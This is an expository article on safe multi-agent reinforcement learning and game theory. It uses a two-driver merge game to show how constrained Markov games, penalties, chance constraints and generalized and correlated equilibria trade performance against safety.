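# Safe Decision-Making Algorithms for Competing Agents: Trading Performance against Safety

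## What safety means when agents compete

Safe decision-making algorithms choose actions that perform well, for example in speed or profit, while keeping a given harm, such as collisions or losses, below a limit. Much of the research concerns a single agent, which might be a robot arm, a power-grid controller or a program that proposes drug doses. In the competitive case, several agents with different aims share a setting, as cars do at a junction, trading programs do in a market and rival firms' robots do in a warehouse. Each agent's performance and safety then depend partly on what the others do. A driver who never speeds can still be hit by another car, and if a driver always brakes for others, some of them will soon start to rely on it.

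Game theory describes what agents with conflicting interests will do. Most of the algorithms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The combination is new, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) find in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* that most existing work on safety with several agents deals with cooperative teams.

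### Markov games, equilibrium and exploitability

The usual model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ of its surroundings, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number that measures performance. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The model treats any other agents as part of the surroundings and assumes their behavior is fixed. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) proposed a more general model for learning agents, the Markov game, in which the other agents adapt too.

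Two delivery robots in a narrow corridor make a simple Markov game. The state is the pair of positions; each robot steps forward, steps back or waits, and earns a reward on reaching its own door. Whether a step forward succeeds depends on whether the other robot is standing in the way. In general, $n$ agents act at the same time, and both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$. A policy $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, from what it observes. Its performance is the expected total reward

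$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

A cost function $c_i$ measures harm separately from reward. It assigns a number to each harmful event, say 1 for every bump in the corridor. The expected total cost $C_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$ has the same form as $V_i$, with $c_i$ in place of $r_i$. Kushwaha and colleagues call a Markov game with such costs a constrained Markov game. In the cooperative version, for example in *SafeDiSTL* (2026), all agents share one reward, one cost and one budget per episode, so no agent gains by pushing a teammate towards the limit. Competing agents have separate rewards, so one may gain by pushing another towards the limit.

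Agents compete to varying degrees. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. In matching pennies, the standard example, both players show a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In a general-sum game, the rewards can add up to anything, so the players may share some interests, as in traffic. Littman's paper covers two players with opposed goals, and *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* extends the framework to general-sum games.

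A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies $\pi^*$ from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

In matching pennies the equilibrium has both players showing heads half the time. For two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy also carries a promise. John von Neumann proved in 1928, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts, that

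$$v^* = \max_{x}\,\min_{y}\, V_1(x,y) = \min_{y}\,\max_{x}\, V_1(x,y),$$

where $x$ runs over player 1's policies and $y$ over player 2's. The number $v^*$ is the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium policy earns at least that much on average against any opponent. General-sum games offer no such promise: an equilibrium policy there may do badly as soon as somebody else departs from the equilibrium.

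Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the promise. For player 1 it is

$$\delta_1(\pi_1) = v^* - \min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Suppose a player of matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time. Against an opponent who always shows tails, that player averages $0.7\times(-1)+0.3\times 1 = -0.4$ a round. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0.4. Published figures may not be directly comparable because conventions differ. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) and *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) add the two players' shortfalls, while *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages them.

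Timbers and colleagues also show that an ordinary match can reveal little about an agent's weaknesses. They trained an agent by a standard reinforcement-learning method on Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker, and played it against a strategy from an algorithm that converges to equilibrium. The agent lost 0.72 a game. Against the best possible opponents, it would have lost about 2.4 a game, or 4.78 summed over the two seats. Uniformly random play would have lost 4.74 on the same two-seat total, so by this measure the agent was slightly worse after 100,000 games of training than if it had had none.

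### Two drivers at a merge

A much smaller game can show how safety and performance interact. Two drivers reach a merge at the same time, and each chooses Go or Yield. The table gives driver 1's payoff, then driver 2's, then the cost.

| | Driver 2 goes | Driver 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 goes | 2, 2; cost 1 | 4, 1; cost 0 |
| Driver 1 yields | 1, 4; cost 0 | 3, 3; cost 0 |

A collision still has a payoff of 2 because the payoff measures only progress along the road. Only the cost includes the damage.

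Let driver 1 go with probability $p$ and driver 2, independently, with probability $q$. Driver 1's expected payoff is

$$2pq + 4p(1-q) + (1-p)q + 3(1-p)(1-q) = 3 + p - 2q.$$

By symmetry, driver 2 expects $3 + q - 2p$. The expected cost here is the probability of a collision, $pq$.

The term $+p$ determines the outcome. Whatever the other driver does, switching from Yield to Go adds 1 to a driver's own payoff and takes 2 from the other's. Without a limit on cost, the only Nash equilibrium is for both drivers to go, so they earn 2 each and collide every time. Both performance and safety would be better if both yielded, since they would earn 3 each and never collide, but either driver could then gain 1 by going.

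### Four meanings of safety

The commonest meaning in machine learning is an expected cost within a budget. For one agent, the model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book:

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the safety budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and put this one's popularity down to convenience: costs add up over time exactly as rewards do, so the same mathematics handles both. If the numbers of states and actions are finite and the model is known, the problem becomes a linear program. Its unknowns are the frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state, and total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of them.

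The best policy under a budget often has to randomise. Suppose driver 2 goes half the time, whatever driver 1 does, and driver 1 may cause at most 0.2 collisions per merge. If driver 1 goes with probability $p$, the constraint is $0.5p \le 0.2$, so $p$ can be at most 0.4. At $p = 0.4$, driver 1 earns $3 + 0.4 - 1 = 2.4$. Always yielding would earn only 2, and always going would break the budget by causing 0.5 collisions per merge.

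With several agents, the constraint becomes $C_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \le d_i$, so which choices are safe for agent $i$ depends on what the others do. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) defines the set of safe deviations available to each player from each joint strategy, and assumes that this set is never empty. The paper justifies this assumption by positing a void action, which has no gain and no cost whatever the others do. At the merge, Yield meets the no-cost condition, but on a motorway no action does, since even stopping dead is hazardous. When safe choices depend on other players, the usual solution concept is the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by switching to another strategy that satisfies its constraints.

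A stricter meaning is no failure in any state. If $F$ is the set of failure states, the requirement is

$$\Pr(s_t \in F) = 0 \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

and among competitors it has to hold against every policy the others might use. Engineers need it where a single violation is final. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot's motors: one excess can ruin the hardware, and good behaviour on all other steps does not repair it. A driver at the merge who knows nothing about the other can meet this standard only by yielding with certainty. In longer games the methods look for a safe set, the states from which an agent can avoid failure for ever.

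Game theorists also use the word for a guaranteed payoff, the amount a player secures whatever the others do. The highest such guarantee is

$$\max_{\pi_i}\min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}).$$

A payoff guarantee protects the agent's own performance and has no term for harm. At the merge, driver 1's payoff is lowest when driver 2 goes, which leaves driver 1 with $1 + p$. The policy with the highest guarantee is therefore $p = 1$, where driver 1 always goes and never gets less than 2. But the worst-case probability of a collision is $p$, so each extra hundredth of guaranteed payoff adds a percentage point of collision risk. "The agent plays safe" could therefore mean that driver 1 always goes, to protect its payoff, or that it never goes, to avoid a collision.

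The remaining meaning of safety, no harm to third parties, has no standard formula because third parties are not players in the game. Two drivers who avoid each other by swerving onto the pavement have a collision cost of zero, even though they endanger pedestrians. Two sellers who stop undercutting each other may stay within all their set limits while their customers pay more. A designer can include third parties' losses in a cost function and then apply a budget or a ban on failure as before. Without that step, an algorithm may satisfy all its constraints and still harm third parties.

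### Rare harm: chance constraints and tail risk

Average harm can be low because each incident is mild, or because incidents are severe but rare. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 units of harm per trip. A clumsy driver scrapes a bumper on one trip in ten, causing 1 unit of harm each time, for an average of 0.1. A reckless driver crashes on one trip in 10,000, causing 900 units of harm, and causes none on the other trips, for an average of 0.09. Both drivers stay within the limit, and the reckless driver has the lower average.

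A chance constraint limits the probability of failure in place of the average cost:

$$\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

Used without thought it makes matters worse. If any damage counts as failure and $\delta$ is 1%, the clumsy driver fails with 10% and the reckless driver passes with 0.01%. The constraint counts events and ignores their size, so the designer has to decide first which events are bad enough to count. Tail-risk measures look at size as well. The most common is the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

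$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $X$ is the total cost of a trip. For the worst thousandth of trips it is 1 for the clumsy driver, whose worst trips are all scrapes, and 90 for the reckless one, since a tenth of those trips are crashes. The price of this sharper measure is computational. As Kushwaha and colleagues note, such constraints often do not fit the linear structure that makes expected-cost problems tractable.

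Chance constraints are also awkward to work with, so researchers often replace them with something easier. The probability of visiting a failure state at least once never exceeds the expected number of visits, so limiting the expected number to $\delta$ enforces the chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this idea. It assigns a penalty of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe step and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe step. Over $T+1$ steps, these penalties add up to the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the failure probability at or below $\delta$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to $1-\gamma$. A policy can also satisfy the chance constraint but exceed the limit on expected visits. For example, a robot that falls in 1% of runs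 and then lies on the floor for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5, so it violates a limit of 0.02 even though its failure probability is below 2%.

When agents compete, every probability in these formulas depends on the other agents' policies. Suppose another car cuts in front of the reckless driver on one trip in a thousand, and the driver crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. If a rival gains a place by cutting in, and does it on one trip in ten, the crash rate rises from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred and the average cost from 0.09 to 9, even though the driver's own policy has not changed.

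### Why a penalty is not a constraint

The simplest way to make an agent careful is to replace the limit on harm with a penalty, so that the agent maximises $V - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty per unit of harm. A designer who wants a certain level of harm can't set it directly and has to choose $\lambda$, then observe how much harm results.

Sometimes no exchange rate gives the right level. Return to the driver who faces $q = 0.5$ with a budget of 0.2. The penalised payoff is

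$$3 + p - 1 - 0.5\lambda p = 2 + p\,(1 - 0.5\lambda).$$

When $\lambda$ is below 2, the driver always goes, and half of the merges end in a collision. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the driver always yields and earns 2. When $\lambda$ is exactly 2, every value of $p$ gives the same score, so maximizing the score doesn't determine whether the driver uses $p = 0.4$, the value the constraint requires.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same thing in a monitoring task with several states. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to move or stay solves the task, with a third of the time spent in each place. If the designer instead rewards time in each region by a fixed weight, the agent can fail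 to meet the requirements. When both weights are below 1, it spends as much time as it can at the base, which is half. When the larger weight is above 1, it settles permanently in that region. When both weights are 1, all policies score equally. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep changing the weights while the agent acts, so that its behaviour switches back and forth and meets the requirements on average over time.

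Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none produced 70%. A method that starts from the limit and adjusts the coefficient during training reached 70% for 15 of 20 settings of its step size. Its accuracy was 84%, against 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues grant that a finer search might have found a coefficient that works, so the result is stronger evidence that tuning is laborious than that no fixed penalty would work.

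Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports that when a simulated four-legged robot was trained to run in a circle, a penalty of 1 led to policies that severely violated the safety constraint, while a penalty of 5 kept the robot from ever learning to earn any reward.

Penalties suit soft preferences for which nobody can name a threshold, as Ramirez and colleagues accept. Constraints, like penalties, may hold in training but fail on new data. A penalty can even enforce a strict ban. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives conditions under which a large enough penalty for failure makes the best policy safe, and finds that the size needed depends on the discounting, the rewards and the system's dynamics. Setting the penalty very high to be sure can harm exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth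 penalties on the excess over a limit, such as the squared excess, typically match the constraint exactly only as the coefficient grows without bound.

For an agent with rivals, "the dynamics of the system" include the rivals' behavior. At the merge, driver 1 switches from Go to Yield when the penalty exceeds $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability that the other driver goes. A penalty of 1.5 makes driver 1 yield to someone who goes 80% of the time, because the threshold is 1.25, but go every time against someone who goes 50% of the time, because the threshold is then 2. Anyone who tuned the penalty against the first of these drivers would conclude that it prevents all collisions, yet half of the merges with the second would end in a crash.

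### A different trade-off curve for each opponent

A single agent faces one trade-off between performance and safety. Each budget $d$ has a best achievable reward, and plotting that reward against $d$ gives the Pareto frontier, a curve on which neither performance nor safety can improve unless the other gets worse. Setting a budget selects a point on this curve.

With an opponent, the curve exists only once the opponent's policy is fixed. Everything that remains is then an ordinary single-agent problem, a fact that Timbers and colleagues exploit when they train a program to beat a given player. A different opponent policy gives a different problem. Against a driver who goes with probability $q > 0$, driver 1 can afford $p = d/q$, up to a maximum of 1, and earns

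$$v_q(d) = 3 - 2q + \min(1,\, d/q).$$

| Driver 2 goes with probability | Best payoff, budget 0 | Best payoff, budget 0.1 | Best payoff, budget 0.25 | Payoff with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2 |

The curves differ in both height and slope. Accepting the first 0.1 of collision risk raises the payoff by 0.4 against the mildest driver in the table, but by only 0.1 against the driver who always goes. The performance lost to a safety limit can therefore be stated only for a specific opponent.

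Assumptions about other agents also matter in practice. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) simulated three cars at a crossing with a 5% limit on the probability of a violation. One planner treated the crossing as a game and computed policies for all three cars together. The other controlled a single car and treated the others as moving obstacles on predicted paths. Over 100 runs, the game planner got all cars across in 4.8 seconds on average with a 2% collision rate, while the single-car planner took 9.6 seconds and had no collisions. Both stayed within the limit, and a difference of two crashes in 100 runs is too small to rank them on safety. The gain in speed is large, but it depends on the game planner being given every car's objective and dynamics and acting as a central coordinator,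 which rival firms would be unlikely to accept.

An opponent that changes its strategy can also move an agent from one curve to another. Suppose driver 1 has seen driver 2 go a quarter of the time and, with a collision budget of 0.1, chooses $p = 0.4$ for an expected payoff of 2.9. If driver 2 then goes every time, the collision rate rises to 0.4, four times the budget, and driver 1's payoff drops to 1.4. Driver 2's payoff rises from 2.45 to 3.2, so driver 2 benefits from the change if it is not held responsible for the collisions.

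## Equilibrium when players share a safety limit

Driver 2 could profit from extra collisions in the last example because only driver 1 had a limit. Suppose a road authority now caps the collision rate for both. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has to withstand every deviation, including those that break the cap. A generalized Nash equilibrium has to withstand only those that an agent's own limit permits. In a Markov game, it is a set of independent policies $\pi^*$ such that every agent $i$ satisfies $C_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \le d_i$ and

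$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_i \text{ with } C_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}^*) \le d_i.$$

An agent with several kinds of cost has one limit for each.

These limits are coupling constraints, since $C_i$ depends on every agent's policy. A coupling constraint is common if all agents face the same one, like the cap on collisions at a junction. It is playerwise if each agent has its own, as when two haulage firms each limit the damage to their own lorries. The difference affects which deviations are allowed, because under playerwise constraints an agent that changes its policy must stay within its own limit but may push the others over theirs.

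*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) credits the economist Gérard Debreu with introducing games with coupled constraints in 1952, shortly after John Nash's first papers on equilibrium. J. Ben Rosen studied constraints common to all players in 1965. Debreu and Rosen both worked on games with a single round of choices. *Constrained Markov Games* (Altman and Shwartz, 2000) extended the theory to games with many steps.

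### The merge game with a common limit

At the merge, driver 1 goes with probability $p$ and has an expected payoff of $3 + p - 2q$. Driver 2 goes with probability $q$ and has an expected payoff of $3 + q - 2p$. They collide with probability $pq$, which their shared safety limit caps at $0.25$.

Each driver's payoff rises with its own probability of going, so each goes as often as the limit allows. Driver 1 therefore chooses $p = \min(1,\, 0.25/q)$. If $pq$ is below 0.25, at least one driver can go more often, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If $pq$ equals 0.25, neither driver can go more often without breaking the limit, and going less often would lower its payoff. Every pair on the curve $pq = 0.25$ is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium.

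| $p$ | $q$ | Driver 1's payoff | Driver 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 4.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.4 | 2.825 | 2.15 | 4.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 |

The limit fixes the total risk at one collision in four merges but does not determine how often each driver gives way. A driver who goes less than about 37% of the time gets a lower payoff than the 2 it would get without the limit, so the limit gives this driver fewer crashes but a slower journey.

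At the even split, by contrast, a tighter cap makes both drivers faster. With a cap of $d$, the even split is $p = q = \sqrt d$, and each driver earns $3 - \sqrt d$, which is 2.5 at a cap of 25% and 2.9 at a cap of 1%. A single agent can never gain from a tighter cap, because it only removes options. Here, a driver who goes takes more from the other driver's payoff than they add to their own, so limiting both drivers helps both. In the lopsided equilibria, however, a tighter cap hurts the driver who doesn't always go. At a cap of 1%, that driver earns 1.01, while the driver who always goes earns 3.98.

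Playerwise limits can determine who gives way, and the outcome may be a poor one. Suppose driver 1 may be involved in at most 0.24 collisions per merge, and driver 2 in at most 0.25. Any pair that satisfies both limits has $pq \le 0.24$, so driver 2 can always go more often unless it already goes every time. The only equilibrium is therefore $p = 0.24$ and $q = 1$, with payoffs of 1.24 and 3.52. The difference of one percentage point between the limits eliminates every equilibrium except the worst one for driver 1, the more careful driver.

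### Choosing an equilibrium with a single price

One way to choose among the equilibria under a common limit is to give all players the same Lagrange multiplier, that is, the same price per unit of cost. With a price $\lambda_1$, driver 1 maximises

$$3 + p - 2q - \lambda_1(pq - 0.25).$$

Raising $p$ slightly gains driver 1 a benefit of 1 per unit and adds a safety penalty of $\lambda_1 q$ per unit. Driver 1 randomises only if the two are equal, so $\lambda_1 = 1/q$. Likewise, $\lambda_2 = 1/p$ for driver 2. At $p = 0.625$ and $q = 0.4$, the multipliers are 2.5 for driver 1 and 1.6 for driver 2. Setting the multipliers equal gives $p = q = 0.5$, where both are 2.

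Researchers call an equilibrium in which all players face the same penalty rate a variational equilibrium. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) describes it as the outcome of a larger game with an extra, virtual player who sets the rate and gains from raising it when the others exceed the limit. The limit affects the real players' decisions only through this penalty.

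At the merge, the method singles out $(0.5, 0.5)$ only among the pairs in which both drivers randomise. A shared multiplier of 1 also supports $(1, 0.25)$. Driver 2 is indifferent because its gain of 1 from going equals its penalty, while driver 1 gains 1 against a penalty of only 0.25 and would go more often if $p$ could exceed 1. By symmetry, the same multiplier supports $(0.25, 1)$. The uniqueness result in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* does not apply, because it assumes a convex feasible set and, roughly, marginal gains that shrink steadily as the players do more, whereas the gain from going at the merge is always 1.

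The choice also depends on the units of payoff. Doubling all of driver 2's payoffs changes none of the equilibria, since driver 2 still prefers the same things. But it changes driver 2's shadow price to $2/p$, and setting the two shadow prices equal then gives $p \approx 0.71$ and $q \approx 0.35$, so the driver with more at stake now goes less often. Equal shadow prices are therefore a convenient rule for picking one equilibrium, but anyone who uses them as a standard of fairness has to justify the units first.

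### When an equilibrium exists

Debreu's existence theorem assumes that every player has some permitted choice whatever the others do. Rosen's theorem doesn't need that assumption when players share constraints, but it requires the feasible set to be jointly convex, meaning that the average of any two feasible joint strategies must also be feasible. The merge game's feasible set is not jointly convex. Both $(1, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 1)$ meet the limit, but their average, $(0.625, 0.625)$, breaks it by producing collisions 39% of the time. Limits on expected cost typically have this problem, because expected cost involves the product of the players' probabilities when they randomise independently. Debreu's theorem still covers the merge game, because a driver can always yield.

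Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists when players share constraints, under conditions weaker than joint convexity. Each player's payoff and constraints must be concave in that player's own choice, with the others' choices held fixed. Wherever a limit binds, each player must also be able to relax all the binding limits at once by changing only their own choice. At the merge, either driver can do this by going less often.

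The paper's example of a set that breaks the second condition is the set of pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 with $(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0$. These pairs form two squares that touch at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, where neither player can make the product positive by changing only their own number. Player 2 must choose at most one half when $x_1$ is slightly below one half, and at least one half when $x_1$ is slightly above it. Player 2's best choice can therefore jump when $x_1$ barely changes, and the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on best choices that change smoothly.

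Non-convexity also affects the proof. In Nash's argument, all players switch to their best responses at once, and an equilibrium is a point that this step leaves unchanged. At the merge, the step can leave the feasible set. From $(0.25, 0.25)$, each driver's best permitted response is to go every time, but if both do so, they collide at every merge. Jordan and Kamgarpour have the players respond one after another, which keeps every intermediate point within the limit. Their theorem covers single-round games. They leave Markov games, which often lack the concavity the theorem needs, for future work.

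For Markov games with playerwise constraints, the standard assumption is the strong Slater condition. For every agent $i$ and every joint policy $\pi$, it requires some policy $\pi_i'$ with

$$C_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) < d_i.$$

Altman and Shwartz proved that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists if each agent can restore strict safety for itself whatever the others do. The merge game satisfies this condition for any positive budget, because yielding brings the collision rate to zero.

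A budget of exactly zero shows why the inequality has to be strict. With this budget, driver 1 may go as often as it likes if driver 2 never goes, but must always yield if driver 2 goes even once in a million merges. The permitted choices change abruptly, and so do the equilibria. Small positive budgets allow an equilibrium with an even split and a payoff close to 3 each, but at zero the only equilibria are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, where one driver earns 4 and the other 1. Equilibria still exist in this game, but the theorem no longer guarantees them.

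Traffic in general violates the condition more seriously. Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* that the condition would require every vehicle to be able to guarantee that it won't collide with another. A car waiting at a red light, for example, cannot stop the driver behind from running into it.

Without such a guarantee, playerwise limits can rule out equilibrium. In an example from Jordan and Kamgarpour, two players each choose an effort between 0 and 1 and dislike effort. Each player's safety requirement is that the other's effort be at least 0.5. Since a player's own effort doesn't affect its own requirement, either player can cut its effort to zero from any feasible pair. Once both have done so, both requirements fail, so no pair of efforts is both feasible and stable.

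### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

A proof that an equilibrium exists may not give a practical way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, by the kind of fixed-point argument Nash used. The problem is PPAD-complete even for two-player general-sum games, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such an algorithm. Finding a generalized Nash equilibrium is at least as hard, because ordinary games are the special case where the limits never bind.

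Two-player zero-sum games normally have efficient algorithms, but Jordan and Kamgarpour cite proofs that these games become intractable under playerwise coupling constraints. With common constraints, even finding a feasible joint strategy can be NP-hard if the feasible set is not jointly convex, so an algorithm may need to be given a safe starting point.

Correlated equilibrium may avoid this difficulty. A mediator, such as a traffic light, draws a joint action at random and tells each agent only its own part. The outcome is an equilibrium if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation. In a game given by a table of payoffs, these conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, a known result restated in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026).

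The advantage does not extend to all games, even without safety limits. Farina and Zhang (2026) proved in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where a player picks a point in a many-dimensional region with flat sides instead of an action from a short list. Looser notions of equilibrium that rule out fewer kinds of deviation remain tractable in these games.

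### Constrained correlated equilibrium and random deviations

To add safety limits, let $\pi$ be a joint policy that may correlate the agents' actions. A modification $\phi_i$ is a rule by which agent $i$ replaces its recommended action with another, and $\phi_i \circ \pi$ is the joint policy that results. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a feasible $\pi$ such that

$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every } \phi_i \text{ with } C_i(\phi_i \circ \pi) \le d_i.$$

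The definition of equilibrium must allow random modifications to a policy. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) showed in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* that checking deterministic modifications is enough in ordinary Markov games, but that under constraints an agent can have a profitable random modification even when no deterministic one is profitable.

Suppose a traffic light at the merge signals one driver to go and the other to yield, with each driver equally likely to get the green. Each driver then earns $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ and nobody collides. Let the common limit again be 0.25. If driver 1 always runs the red light, the collision rate rises to 0.5, above the limit. Yielding on green lowers a driver's payoff, so neither driver gains from any deterministic deviation that the limit permits. But if driver 1 goes on red with probability one half, collisions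 occur in a quarter of merges, which the limit allows, and driver 1's payoff rises to 2.75. If both drivers do this, the collision rate is 0.5 and each earns only 2.25.

The reason is the same as for the single driver who had to randomise under a budget. The payoff is linear in the mixture of deterministic modifications, so without a limit some deterministic modification is always among the best. A limit can rule out that modification but still allow a mixture that uses it with some probability.

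For the merge, one can work out all the constrained correlated equilibria. Write $a$ for the probability that both drivers go, $b$ that only driver 1 goes, $c$ that only driver 2 goes and $e$ that both yield. If $a < 0.25$, a driver can sometimes ignore a recommendation to yield, so every equilibrium has $a = 0.25$. A driver could also disobey Go a little and Yield a little more, keeping the collision rate constant. This trade gains nothing only if

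$$a\,e \le b\,c.$$

Tossing a coin between the two lopsided equilibria, $(1, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 1)$, satisfies both conditions and gives each driver an expected payoff of 2.375. No constrained correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above 5, which the drivers already reach when each independently goes half the time. At this limit, a signal therefore makes the problem easier to solve but does not improve the best outcome.

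The signal is much more useful when the limit is zero. Going on red even occasionally would cause a collision and break the limit, so the fair traffic light also withstands random deviations. It gives each driver 2.5, as much as the even split under the 25% limit, but without the crashes. A mediator can raise this to 2.99 by telling both drivers to yield 98% of the time and telling each one to go alone 1% of the time. A driver told to yield cannot rule out that the other is going, so no permitted deviation is profitable. This depends on drivers treating the zero limit as absolute.

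In a Markov game, a modification could depend on the entire history of play as well as on the current state and recommendation. Ni and colleagues proved that the definition doesn't need to include such history-dependent modifications, because a policy that withstands every permitted random modification based on the time step, state and recommendation withstands them too. Mixtures of deterministic modifications give another equivalent definition, as long as the limit applies to the mixture as a whole. With mixtures, finding an agent's best deviation is a linear program, though possibly an enormous one. With two actions, ten states and five steps, an agent has $2^{100}$ deterministic modifications. The version with random modifications is therefore more practical for checking an equilibrium, and Ni and colleagues use the mixtures to prove that an equilibrium exists.

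### Existence with a mediator

Some games with playerwise limits have no equilibrium even when players can correlate their actions. In an example by Ni and colleagues, two players each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 needs the outcome (A, A) at least half the time, and player 2 needs (A, B) at least a third of the time. Equivalently, each player incurs a cost of 1 whenever its required outcome does not occur, with a budget of one half for player 1 and two thirds for player 2.

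Playing (A, A) and (A, B) half the time each is a feasible policy. But under any feasible policy, player 2 can replace every recommendation with B. This moves all the probability on (A, A), which is at least one half, to (A, B), and player 2's reward rises by that amount. Player 1's required outcome then never occurs, but player 2 only has to meet its own requirement, which still holds. Since player 2 can deviate this way from every feasible policy, no constrained correlated equilibrium exists. There is no generalized Nash equilibrium either, because any such equilibrium would also be a constrained correlated equilibrium.

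The two players have identical rewards, so the problem comes entirely from their limits. If each player had to respect both limits when deviating, player 2 could not lower the probability of (A, A) below one half. The even mixture of (A, A) and (A, B) would then be an equilibrium, with a reward of one half for each player.

The strong Slater condition fails in this example because, if both players always choose B, neither can produce its required outcome by changing only its own action. The example shows that an equilibrium can fail to exist when the condition does not hold. Ni and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the condition is necessary for playerwise constraints, but particular games may violate it and still have equilibria.

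For common constraints, a much weaker condition suffices. Whenever a joint policy exactly meets one of the limits, each player must be able to mix all of its deterministic modifications, with positive weight on each, and still satisfy all the limits, though no slack is required. At the merge with a limit of 0.25, a driver can do this by putting nearly all the weight on "always yield" and a little on each of the others.

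Ni and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the weaker condition with a two-player game in which each of the four possible outcomes must occur at least a quarter of the time. Only the uniform distribution is feasible, so no player can achieve strict safety and the strong Slater condition fails. But mixing a player's four deterministic modifications with equal probability leaves the distribution uniform, so the weaker condition holds. The single feasible policy is an equilibrium.

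The proof needs both common constraints and correlation. With common constraints, a permitted deviation never leaves the set of feasible joint policies. Correlation makes that set convex when policies are described by how often each state and joint action occurs, because a shared coin toss between two feasible policies has an expected cost midway between theirs. At the merge, a shared coin toss between $(1, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 1)$ keeps the collision rate at 0.25. The rate would be higher if the drivers acted independently, each using the average of their own two probabilities.

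Even the weaker condition excludes absolute bans. If the limit at the merge is zero, any positive weight on "always go" causes collisions if the other driver sometimes goes. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the equilibria found above for that case.

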